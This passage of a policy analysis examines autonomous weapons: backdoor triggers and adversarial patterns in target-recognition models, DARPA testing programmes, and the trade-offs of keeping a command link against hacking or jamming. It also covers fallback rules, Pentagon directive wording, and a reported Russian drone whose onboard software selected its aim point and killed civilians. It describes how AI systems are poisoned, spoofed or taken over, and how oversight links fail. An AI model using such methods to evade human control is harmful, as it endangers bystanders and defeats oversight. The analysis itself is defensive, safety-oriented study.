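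Some tools instead search for the smallest pattern that pushes many different images towards the same answer, since an unusually small one may be a planted trigger. Clean models also have weak spots of this kind, so the tools can raise false alarms. They can also miss a trigger that is large or looks natural. Another option is further training on clean data, which slowly weakened the trigger in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, so an owner who does not know what is in the model cannot tell when to stop.

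### What DARPA's programmes have published

In 2019 DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to develop defences that would work against many kinds of attack. Its best-known public products are testing tools, including Armory, a testbed for running attacks against defences, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patterns in public places. Shared tests are valuable because a defence often works against its inventor's attacks but fails against somebody else's. They do not measure how often a fielded weapon would be fooled.

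A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to find that out. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that most demonstrated attacks were done in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model, and that nobody has a well-developed way to test the AI systems already in military use. SABER will set up a team to try new attacks on autonomous ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises. According to AFCEA, a military electronics association, four months of planning will be followed by nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles.

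The programme concentrates on the kind of model a munition would use. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models in favour of discriminative AI, which sorts inputs into categories such as "radar vehicle" and "bus". In the programme's exercises, attackers may both deceive the model and tamper with the software in which it runs.

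SABER does not appear to have published any results, and companies were still announcing their contracts in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May. The most useful findings may stay secret, since a list of attacks that work on real vehicles would help an enemy.

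### How sure should the munition be before it attacks?

A strict threshold for the recognition score protects people from many of the model's ordinary mistakes. It protects them much less from deliberate deception, because an attacker can design a pattern that pushes the score above the threshold. Woo and Lee suggest adjusting scores to match how often the model is right, and combining several models, but they tested neither.

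A strict threshold also makes the weapon less effective militarily, and the enemy can reduce its effectiveness further. Suppose the search area contains 4 real radar vehicles under netting, 8 decoys in the open and 1,000 civilian lorries and buses. The table shows what share of each group would pass a strict or a loose threshold, with the expected number in brackets. All the figures are invented.

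| Threshold | Real radars | Decoys | Civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20% (0.8) | 70% (5.6) | 0.01% (0.1) |
| Loose | 70% (2.8) | 90% (7.2) | 0.5% (5) |

The decoys score well because their builders want them to look like radars, while the netting lowers the scores of the real ones. If the munition comes across the vehicles in random order and attacks the first that passes, its chance of hitting a civilian vehicle under the strict threshold is roughly

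$$\frac{0.1}{0.8 + 5.6 + 0.1} \approx 1.5\%.$$

Under the loose threshold it is

$$\frac{5}{2.8 + 7.2 + 5} \approx 33\%.$$

The commander may pay more attention to how many munitions it takes to destroy each radar. Under the strict threshold, it takes about eight to destroy one real radar, because most of them hit decoys. Loosening the threshold reduces this to about five, but increases the number of civilian vehicles hit from one for every eight radars destroyed to nearly two for every radar. The commander will know how many munitions are left but may never learn what each one hit.

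Decoys are cheap, so the enemy can use them to add to the pressure to loosen the threshold. With 16 decoys, it takes about 15 munitions per radar at the strict threshold and about eight at the loose one. This can endanger civilians even if the enemy doesn't intend to harm them.

Better recognition would relieve some of the pressure. If training on camouflage doubled the share of real radars that passed the strict threshold, to 40 per cent, the original 8 decoys would raise the number of munitions needed per radar to only about 4.6. That is fewer than with the loose threshold, and no more civilian vehicles would pass as targets. Stein and colleagues' results make some gain of this kind plausible, although they did not measure how often their detector mistook civilian vehicles for military ones.

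Choosing a different area may help even more. In an area with 100 civilian vehicles instead of 1,000, the loose threshold gives about a 5 per cent chance of hitting one. The owner could also have the maker set and sign a minimum threshold, which units in the field could raise but not lower. A commander short of munitions might then ask for a broader target type, so whoever approves the threshold should also approve the list of targets.

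## Should the weapon stay connected to its commanders?

A weapon that may operate near civilians should usually keep a link that lets its commanders stop it, and that link should do as little else as possible. Stopping the weapon limits the harm if it malfunctions or circumstances change after launch. But an enemy who breaks into the link might take over many weapons at once, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely this is. Having no link makes most sense for short flights and for places without civilians.

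### What a link lets commanders do

The crew of the radar-hunting munition can use a link to recall it or abort an attack seconds before impact. They can also change its orders, for example by removing a village from the search area after refugees arrive there. If the link carries reports back, they can check the munition's position and whether it is still running the software they loaded.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a human operator with these powers acts as a fail-safe, who may not prevent the first failure but can stop more from following. Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do, if it failed, before anyone could correct it. This depends on the warhead, the ammunition, the weapon's reach and the time between failure and correction. A link to the operator can shorten that time from hours to minutes.

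Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy can search for hours. If the same fault made both mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the Harpy would have much more time and space to find a friendly radar. Commanders could stop launching either weapon, but he notes that they may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air.

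An operator also needs to know when to intervene. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at a suspected Serbian radar. As it approached, video from its nose showed what looked like a church steeple, and three seconds before impact an officer steered it into an empty field. Without that video, the weapon would probably have hit the church.

An isolated weapon gives its owner no such warning. Vignard asks how operators who cannot communicate with a weapon would know that it was working correctly and that nobody had compromised it. Scharre credits John Borrie, a UN researcher, with the related point that a weapon ignoring commands can disrupt its owner's operations even if it attacks nothing, because friendly forces have to avoid it as they would a minefield.

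### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In one case, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a radar-homing missile, and the system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed. The operator approved the shot, which killed the crew.

Commanders then kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, a battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operator switched it to "ready", either not knowing or forgetting that it was in automatic mode, and it fired. The battery's missile hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why the missile had homed in on that aircraft.

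People made mistakes in both shootdowns, but Scharre points out that the crews quickly regained control and stopped the batteries before one mistake became many. He thinks that a Patriot that nobody could stop could have repeated the Tornado error, given enough encounters with friendly aircraft. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties around 60 Patriot batteries, so there were many such encounters. In one, the day after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar.

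This is plausible, but it compares real events with a hypothetical weapon. Even with crews present, 2 of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. An Army investigation criticised a culture of trusting the system without question. If operators approve whatever the software proposes, they can limit the damage only after the first people have been killed.

The Patriot crews also had physical access to their weapons and could disable the batteries by hand, as Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out, so they did not need a radio link. But a software "kill switch" works only if the link survives and the weapon still responds to commands. An intruder who turns a munition on the wrong target could also switch off its recall. The Patriot case therefore supports keeping people able to stop a weapon, but it is much weaker evidence that a radio link would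 let them do so.

### What a link gives an enemy

A flaw in the software that reads radio messages can let an attacker into the weapon. According to Defense One, someone who hijacks a remotely piloted drone has to replicate its controls to fly it, but an intruder in an autonomous weapon only needs to change its high-level instructions. Sending a false search area to 1,000 munitions would take no more pilots than sending it to one.

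An enemy who cannot break into the communications link may still be able to jam it. Jamming is especially dangerous if commanders approved a large search area because they expected to be able to recall the munition.

Radio transmissions can also reveal where the weapon and its crew are. Two receivers in different places can each measure the direction of a signal, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. A munition that sends video may help air defences find it, and a ground station that sends orders may attract artillery fire.

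Scharre calls cutting a weapon's communications link to protect it from hackers "a strange choice". Malware can still get in during maintenance, such as on a USB stick, and without a link the owner cannot regain control afterwards. He concludes that isolation may make a break-in somewhat less likely but could make its consequences far worse.

Scharre is right that an attacker can still get into an isolated weapon by other routes, such as the depot. But an attacker who uses the depot must act before launch, while one who uses the communications link can wait until the munitions are flying and then try to reach them all. Which danger is greater depends on probabilities that Scharre does not estimate.

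### A calculation for 1,000 munitions

Suppose a state launches 1,000 munitions, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that makes it attack the wrong target. All the figures here are invented. Without a link, the expected number of unintended engagements (the average over many such campaigns) is

$$1000 \times \frac{1}{1000} = 1.0.$$

Suppose a link lets operators stop 40 per cent of these attacks, which leaves 0.6. The link also creates a one-in-10,000 chance that an enemy takes over the whole fleet and turns every munition on the wrong target. The new total is

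$$0.6 + 1000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 0.7.$$

The link therefore reduces unintended engagements on average. It prevents an expected 0.4 of them, but a takeover would cause 1,000, so the link stops reducing the total when the chance of a takeover exceeds 0.4 divided by 1,000, or 4 in 10,000.

The average doesn't show how much the worst case differs. If faults are independent, the isolated fleet has a 37 per cent chance of no unintended engagements and about one chance in nine million of ten or more. The link raises the chance of none to 55 per cent, but it also raises the chance of ten or more to about one in 10,000, and nearly all of that is the chance of 1,000 wrongful attacks at once.

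An owner could reasonably consider 1,000 wrongful attacks in one afternoon more than 1,000 times as bad as a single one, because together they might start a war. If each attack in a takeover is more than four times as bad as an isolated mistake, keeping the link is no longer the better choice.

Nobody knows whether the chance of such a takeover is above or below 4 in 10,000 for a real weapon. The public record contains no confirmed takeover of this kind, and testing is unlikely to settle the question. An owner would need about 7,500 realistic attack trials without a single success to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was below that figure.

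### How the assumptions change the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the highest chance of a takeover at which the link still does no harm on average.

| Change to the example | Expected number without a link | Expected number with a link | Break-even chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Operators stop only 10% of faulty attacks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
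| Faults are ten times rarer | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| A takeover is ten times likelier | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4 in 10,000 |
| A takeover can reach only 100 munitions | 1.0 | 0.61 | 40 in 10,000 |

Stopping 40 per cent of faulty attacks may be optimistic. The crews in GAO's tests seldom noticed intruders, and jamming the link half the time would cut the figure to 20 per cent. Vignard adds that machine-learning systems sometimes behave in surprising ways that turn out to be useful. Operators who get used to this are less able to treat surprising behaviour as a sign that something is wrong.

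The case for keeping a link weakens as munitions become more reliable, because commanders have fewer faults to correct through it while the risk of a takeover stays the same. If a manufacturer improves the recognition model but not the radio's security, takeovers through the link could eventually become the main cause of unintended engagements.

Limiting how many munitions one break-in can reach helps most. The owner can do this by giving each group of 100 its own keys and ground station. If the enemy attacks all ten groups separately, with the same chance of success each time, the average returns to 0.7, but one success affects only 100 munitions. Groups that run the same software may still share a flaw. Varied code avoids this, but Vignard describes a trade-off with common standards, which help weapons work together. Launching the munitions in waves also limits the number in the air at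 once, with or without a link.

The example understates the risk of isolation because it assumes that isolated munitions fail independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-10,000 chance that someone planted malicious code in the whole fleet before launch, and that the code disables the recall. This adds 0.1 expected wrongful attacks to both totals, so the link still helps on average. But the isolated fleet now has a one-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 wrongful attacks, and adding the link only doubles that chance. The greater the risk of tampering at suppliers and depots, the less isolation protects against the worst case.

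The example also leaves out recalls for reasons other than faults. Suppose a ceasefire has a one-in-100 chance of beginning while 100 munitions are in the air, all of which would go on to attack something. Without a link, this adds 1.0 expected unintended uses, as many as all the faults combined. A link that can carry only an abort command could prevent most of them if the enemy does not jam it.

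### Partial links

The owner can choose an arrangement between a full link and none. In all the arrangements below, an attacker can still get in through the ground station, but what they can do from there depends on which orders the munition accepts.

| Arrangement | What an operator can still do | What an attacker can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Receive-only link | Recall, abort and change orders, but get no reports | The munition's receiver; the crew's transmitter gives away its position |
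| Abort-only commands | Stop the munition | The receiver, mainly to waste munitions with forged aborts |
| Scheduled contact windows | Everything, after a wait | The receiver, during the windows |
| Directional or hard-to-detect radio | Everything, usually at shorter range or with less data | The link, but from fewer places |
| Independent back-up link | Reach the munition when the main link fails | A second receiver |
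| Links between munitions | Reach one munition through another | Possibly the whole swarm, through one munition |
| Fibre-optic cable | Everything, within the cable's length | The cable itself, by cutting it |

A receive-only munition never transmits, so an enemy cannot find it by its radio signals. It suits recalls prompted by outside events, such as a ceasefire or friendly troops entering the search area. It would not have saved the Serbian church, because the officer needed to see the video.

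If the munition accepts only abort commands, someone who steals the key can abort the attack but not redirect the munition. This protection fails if a flaw in the radio software gives an attacker access to the main computer. A designer can prevent that by connecting the abort receiver only to a one-way switch in the firing circuit. The switch can cut power to the warhead but cannot restore it, so even an attacker who controls the receiver cannot detonate the warhead.

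A link can be both receive-only and abort-only. Suppose that, without reports from the munitions, operators can stop only 15 per cent of faulty attacks, but the chance of a takeover falls to one in 100,000. The expected number of unintended engagements is then 0.85 + 0.01 = 0.86. This is higher than the 0.7 expected with a full link, but the chance of 1,000 wrongful attacks is a tenth as high. If a ceasefire is a realistic possibility, such a link provides much of the benefit of a full one.

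Listening only in scheduled windows reduces exposure but delays orders. If the munition listens for one minute in every 20, an abort order is delayed by about nine minutes on average, and a munition flying at 150 km/h travels more than 20 kilometres in that time. The windows also give little protection against someone who has stolen the key. An enemy who learns the schedule can jam only the minutes that matter, so the schedule needs to be secret and hard to predict.

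Directional radio concentrates the signal in a narrow beam, while other techniques spread it thinly over many frequencies so that it is hard to distinguish from noise. Scharre expects capable armed forces to have jam-resistant links, though with limited range and bandwidth. He suggests putting a person in a nearby vehicle to approve each target. The weapon could send that person an image of the target at a fairly low data rate. Requiring approval would make the weapon semi-autonomous and prevent many mistakes, but the person would be closer to the enemy.

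A second link helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If the enemy can jam each link half the time, and the links fail independently, both fail only a quarter of the time. But one powerful jammer may block both, and if both run through the same ground station, one intruder can control both. A backup link that accepts only abort commands adds the least danger.

Munitions can also relay messages to one another, so a recall can reach one behind a hill. Russia appears to be adding such links. Il Giornale's *Fibra ottica e software per i droni russi* describes a Ukrainian think tank's report on Chinese mesh modems, radios that pass data from one drone to the next. Investigators found traces of them in the wreckage of long-range Geran and Gerbera drones and, since February 2026, have regularly found them on shorter-range attack drones. But an infected munition could use these links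 to attack its neighbours. Each munition should therefore be able to pass on a signed order without being able to change it, and should trust its neighbours no more than any other sender.

### Fibre-optic drones in Ukraine

Fibre-optic drones are the best test of whether a weapon can stay connected under heavy jamming. A cable thinner than fishing line unwinds behind the drone, carrying commands out and video back. Russia first used these drones on a large scale in Kursk in August 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. By early 2026, Ukraine had approved more than 80 designs of its own.

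With a cable, a pilot can fly behind terrain that would block a radio signal and see clear video all the way to the target. The cable also protects the drone from its own side's jammers, which often disable radio-controlled drones by mistake, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia's fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025). The lack of a radio signal also makes the drone harder to find. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* reports that the drone's electronics give off only very weak signals, and that current ways of stopping it require physical access to the cable and have not worked very well. One Ukrainian method is a rotating barbed-wire barrier that snags and breaks the cable, Tom's Hardware reports.

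Both sides now use many of these drones, but estimates of their share differ. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they make up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. Il Giornale puts their share of Russia's front-line drones at 60 per cent in early 2026.

The National Guard may not be typical of Ukraine's forces. EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage* cites a former defence minister as saying that Ukraine was supplying more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month, or about 600,000 a year. That is about a fifth of the three million small attack drones that Ukraine planned to make in 2026, although fibre's share may have risen since then.

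Most reported ranges for fibre-optic drones are between 30 and 50 kilometres. In November 2026, an adviser to Ukraine's president said that Russia was flying its Molniya drones on cables up to 30 kilometres into Ukrainian territory, according to Слово и дело's *«Флэш» заявил, что на фронте рф применяет «Молнии» с управлением через оптоволокно* (2026). One Ukrainian unit has a model that reaches about 40 kilometres, and an expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentions 50-kilometre cables. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* gives a figure of 62 miles (100 kilometres), which is far above the others and needs confirmation.

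The cost of fibre has become a serious limit. The price of high-quality fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Enough for a 30-kilometre flight can cost almost $1,000. A Ukrainian drone operator quoted by DroneXL (2026) said his unit used to pay $300 for a 50-kilometre spool and now pays about $2,500. Data centres compete for the same fibre, and most of the supply comes from China, where some companies have refused to sell to Ukraine.

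Some Ukrainian makers are therefore choosing wireless control or Starlink satellite terminals, which cost about $300. This may be good value, but it once again gives the enemy a radio link to attack.

Fibre also suits a front line that moves slowly. The University of Georgia's *Fiber-optic drones show profound limits of 'cutting-edge' weapons* argues that an army advancing over hundreds of miles could not launch thousands of drones that each trail 30 miles of cable, because its vehicles would get tangled in the cable.

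The radar-hunting munition could not use a cable in its present form. In a two-hour flight at 150 km/h, it would need 300 kilometres of fibre, which would cost roughly $9,000 and be about six times as long as the longest cable RUSI's expert mentions. It would also circle over its own cable. But fibre limits how far a weapon can travel more than how long it can operate. 24 Канал's *Украина нашла новое применение для дронов на оптоволокне* reports that Ukrainian units use fibre-optic drones for ambushes. A drone waiting on the ground beside a road uses no extra cable while its pilot watches.

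The cable-controlled drones in Ukraine show that an army can often protect a link from jamming instead of giving it up, at least over a few tens of kilometres. They provide less evidence about cyberattack, because a cable stops an enemy from sending commands by radio but does not protect the ground station from malware. Pilots also fly most of these drones themselves, so the war has not tested a cable as a way to supervise weapons that select their own targets.

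### Which missions need a link?

A munition needs a link more the longer it flies, because it has more chances to malfunction, the situation has more time to change, and operators have more time to notice. A crew could seldom discover and correct a mistake in the four and a half minutes that a HARM missile flies, so a link would give attackers a way in for little benefit. The need is much greater for a munition that searches for two hours.

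The case for a link is stronger near civilians, because more civilian vehicles raise the fault rate while the chance of a takeover stays about the same. A takeover would also do more harm there, however. In the 1,000-munition example, doubling the fault rate doubles the break-even chance of a takeover from 4 to 8 in 10,000.

A link to commanders is less useful and more dangerous against a stronger adversary, because the adversary can jam more recall orders and has a better chance of breaking in. A stronger adversary may also be better at planting code before launch, and a link might help the owner discover that code. That possibility weakens the case for isolation but probably doesn't reverse it, since a state that can infect a fleet in the depot can probably also make the munitions send false reports.

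A munition that searches farmland dotted with villages should have a full link if the enemy is an armed group with little technical skill. A short-range missile fired at a strong navy's warship on the open sea can reasonably have no link. A receive-only abort link is a sensible compromise for a weapon that spends hours searching that sea, because a ceasefire could begin while it is still flying. A gun that defends a ship needs no radio link for supervision, because it can have a wired connection and a crew who can disable it by hand.

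Autonomous patrols during a crisis need a link to commanders even if there are few civilians. Scharre warns that sending an armed, fully autonomous drone on patrol before a war has begun could leave the drone to decide whether to start fighting. If the link is unreliable, the drone's owner can send it unarmed.

The hardest case is a munition that searches a populated area for a long time during a conflict with a strong state. The enemy will probably jam or attack the link, but without a link nobody can correct the munition's mistakes. The owner can shorten the flight, shrink the search area, or have someone nearby approve each target over a short-range link. If the mission allows none of these, a weapon that searches for its own targets is the wrong choice.

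## What should the weapon do when its link fails or it may have been hacked?

A weapon that selects its own targets should normally stop attacking if it loses its link near civilians, and it should disarm if its software may have been compromised. Every fallback behaviour carries some risk, because an enemy who can cause the fault can also choose when and where the weapon falls back. In the war in Ukraine, however, jamming has led both sides to build drones that can finish an attack without a link, and Russia has apparently tested some that select their own targets.

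### What an enemy gains from each fallback behaviour

If an enemy jams the radar-hunting munition's link an hour into its flight, the munition does whatever its makers decided long before, and the enemy may know what they decided.

| Fallback behaviour | What an enemy gains by triggering it | Who may be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The munition leaves, and its route may reveal the launch site | The crew, if it comes back armed |
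| Loiter until the link returns | Time to shoot it down or move the target | People below when its fuel runs out |
| Land | An intact munition to study | Whoever finds the warhead |
| Self-destruct | The loss of a munition for the price of some jamming | People below the explosion |
| Disarm and come down | The same, plus a wreck to study | Anyone it falls on |
| Attack only targets already approved | Commanders can't call off the attack | People who have come near the target since approval |
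| Continue searching | A munition that nobody can recall | Anyone near something it mistakes for a target |

Returning to base works well for civilian drones in peacetime. But a munition needs an accurate position to get home, and an enemy who jams its link will often jam or forge satellite navigation signals too. Iran says it captured the American RQ-170 drone this way, though its account is disputed.

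Landing is a poor choice for any weapon with a warhead, and it also lets the enemy recover the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian investigators could read the terrain images and target categories in recovered Russian drones because the modules had no encryption.

Disarming a weapon keeps it from exploding, but it can still hurt someone if it crashes. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second carries about 225 joules, enough to injure someone severely. A 15-kilogram munition flying at 150 km/h would carry about 13,000 joules. Sabouri also notes that a wheeled robot can stop when it fails, whereas a failure will probably destroy a drone. It is therefore much easier to design a safe fallback for a ground weapon.

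If the weapon keeps searching for targets after losing its link, the enemy has the least military reason to jam it, because jamming no longer protects the radars. This option appeals to commanders but puts bystanders at the greatest risk. Attacking only approved targets is safer, but the radar-hunting munition would then have nothing to attack, because nobody approves its targets individually.

These behaviours work better combined. Near villages, the munition could circle for two minutes in case the link comes back, then fly to an empty area the crew chose before launch and disarm there. The enemy still gets rid of a munition with little effort, but the people most likely to be hurt are no longer underneath it. Over open sea, it could self-destruct at once. For a gun that defends a ship, the safest fallback is probably to keep firing, since its crew is on board.

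### When the munition can't trust itself

If the enemy has only jammed the link, the munition's computer still works and can carry out any of these behaviours. But if the computer that steers the munition may have been hacked, the munition can't safely return, loiter or land, because the intruder may have rewritten its fallback instructions.

The firing gate can block the warhead without that computer, so disarming is the best response to a suspected intrusion. The munition should try to reach an empty area only after disarming, and that attempt may fail.

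The gate needs a way to detect that something is wrong. It could require the main computer to pass a software check every few seconds, and lock the warhead permanently after several failures. A careful intruder might fake a passing result, so the gate would still need its limits on area and time.

### What the Pentagon's rules require when communications fail

The United States once had an explicit rule for some weapons that lose their link. The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not attack targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". An armed drone that lost contact with its pilot could finish attacking a tank the pilot had picked, but it could not choose another one to attack.

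The Department of Defense's 2023 version has no equivalent clause. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

Two detailed reviews of the new text seem not to mention the omission. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, writes that the substance of the semi-autonomous definition has not changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the deletion of a different passage, about losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties". An official told the organisation that the Pentagon had removed the word "control" for technical accuracy. The new text still requires designers to consider interference by unauthorised parties.

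The drafters may have thought the 2012 lost-communications clause was redundant. A drone designed to choose its own targets whenever its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior review anyway. Senior officials could also approve exceptions to the clause, so it was not an absolute ban.

The omission matters more for a weapon that starts choosing targets by accident. The old clause covered how the weapon would behave without communications, which testers can check by cutting the link. The new wording depends on what the weapon's owner intends, and owners don't intend software faults or intrusions. The 2023 text still has a general requirement that designers minimise causes of failure, including degraded communications, but test teams can no longer point to a specific rule about a lost link.

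Both versions require an autonomous weapon to end an engagement, or get further input from an operator, if it cannot finish within the limits its commander intended. The 2012 limits covered only time, and the 2023 version added geographic area and other constraints. Neither version requires the weapon to stop just because its link has failed, so a jammed munition that stays within those limits may keep searching.

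Scharre also notes that the 2023 text dropped a condition on operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle. Under the 2012 text, such a weapon could skip senior review only if it was located with people, who could shut it down by hand. If a remote weapon of this kind loses its link, there may be nobody close enough to switch it off.

The wording may change again. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a Bloomberg story. No revised directive appears to be public.

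### Why permission should be harder to regain than to lose

A weapon that has correctly stopped attacking needs a rule for when it may start again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this the recovery problem. He uses "permission state" to mean the set of actions a weapon's software may take without new human input.

Suppose the radar-hunting munition loses its link and its satellite position, and its software withdraws permission to attack. A few seconds later, it receives one clean position reading. If that reading alone restores full permission, an enemy can control when the munition may attack by turning the interference on and off. The enemy could jam it while it passes over real radars, then let it recover over a valley full of lorries. Oktenli adds that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous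 jamming and be harder to locate.

He proposes withdrawing permission immediately but restoring it slowly, on sustained evidence. Engineers use the term hysteresis for this kind of gap between the thresholds for switching something off and on. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to avoid constant switching.

Suppose the munition checks its signals once a second, and one check in ten looks clean by chance even though the jamming has not stopped. (The numbers are invented, and each check is independent.) If one clean check restores permission, the chance that the munition wrongly regains it within a minute is

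$$1 - 0.9^{60} \approx 99.8\%.$$

If it needs ten clean checks in a row, the chance of regaining permission wrongly during an entire two-hour flight is less than one in a million:

$$7200 \times 0.1^{10} \approx 7 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The price is a delay of ten seconds once the jamming really ends.

A longer wait protects less well against a deliberate enemy than against chance, because the enemy can switch off the jammer for ten seconds or forge ten good positions in a row. The munition therefore also needs some evidence that the enemy doesn't control. Oktenli suggests independent corroboration or fresh input from an operator. For the munition, corroboration could be agreement between the satellite position and its inertial sensors. If the link has returned, the munition should first check for a recall, so that the enemy can't restore its permission without also giving the crew a chance to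 stop it.

Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If the munition loses track of a lorry and then finds a similar one, its earlier permission to attack should lapse. He wants testers to record what a weapon is allowed to do throughout a simulated attack, and to check whether pulses of interference can make it regain permission too early. Testing only whether the recognition model was fooled would miss these changes in permission.

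Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on evidence that has failed, in reply to the objection that an enemy will jam continuously to create an area where these weapons can't attack. The weapon could still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return, and it might still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors give consistent readings.

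This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. A munition that needs outside confirmation before attacking will be useless under constant jamming, and its owner will have to accept that or use another weapon. But a jammer gives away its position whenever it transmits, so using one to maintain a sanctuary is dangerous for the jammer's crew. Oktenli offers a design principle but no test results. He does not propose one waiting time for all weapons, because a gun facing a salvo of missiles can't wait as long as a munition circling near a village.

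### How jamming pushed drones towards guiding themselves

A radio-controlled attack drone is most likely to lose its link just before impact, as it descends behind trees or buildings and approaches the jammers around its target. Terminal guidance is software that steers it over this last stretch. The pilot flies close enough to see the target and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the target from one video frame to the next and keeps the drone pointed at it, so the drone can still hit the target if the link is jammed.

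The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS. She estimated that ordinary drones succeed 10 to 20 per cent of the time and drones with autonomous navigation about 70 to 80 per cent. With autonomous navigation, a unit would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and crews may save the more expensive drones for targets they have a good chance of hitting. Even if the true gain were half as large, an army under heavy jamming would find it hard to turn down.

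Bondar reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to roughly half a per cent of the nearly two million drones its industry made that year. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German software company, announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. That was a large increase, but still few compared with the millions of attack drones that Ukraine makes each year.

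According to 2026 evidence reported by Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian investigators have linked Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with versions that start at $249, to four families of Russian weapon. They include the V2U loitering munition (in combat since February 2025), an upgraded Shahed drone and a new cruise missile. This shows that Russia can fit a suitable computer to many kinds of weapon, but not what share of its drones carry one or how often those drones hit their targets.

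### Have drones chosen their own targets?

The strongest public evidence concerns a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people, including a 19-year-old student. The details come from a *New York Times* investigation, which The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* and Tom's Hardware summarise.

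Operators sent the drone towards the petrol station, and onboard software selected the final aim point. Its makers had trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks. But the drone failed to clear a block of flats on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

Evidence suggests that no pilot was involved at the end. Ukrainian air-defence officials said that the group of about six drones sent no radio traffic. Investigators found no remote-control antennas, and the code on the recovered modules listed the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its own but could not confirm how the software worked. The rest of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage.

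Головне в Україні's *NYT*, a Ukrainian summary of the investigation, reports that Russia had previously used AI mostly to guide a drone through jamming at the end of its flight, after a person had decided to strike. But Ukrainian investigators concluded that the onboard computer made that decision in the drones tested over Zaporizhzhia from May to July.

How much the computer decided is debatable. Operators had already chosen the petrol station, and the software arguably picked a point within their target. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. But Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* also cites her view that Russia's technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. Under the American definition, the answer depends on whether the operators' choice covered the particular tank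 or only a general type of object at that location.

The drone killed people because it flew into a block of flats, not because it mistook them for a tank. Better target recognition would not have saved them, but a working link might have, if a pilot had been watching and wanted to avoid the building.

Ukraine has made similar claims about its own weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told the *New York Times* that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He was in a position to know, but he also had reasons to advertise the technology, and the summaries contain no independent evidence for either claim.

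Jamming doesn't work against a drone that has no link, so defenders in Zaporizhzhia use other methods. Tom's Hardware describes about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and plastic sheets set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

### Does a defence against jamming remove human control?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, argues that lost communications are both the strongest argument for autonomy and the clearest example of its danger. Jamming makes a weapon useless if it needs a link to act, but a weapon that can act without one may attack when nobody can stop it. Every improvement in resistance to jamming would then leave people with less control while the weapon is under attack.

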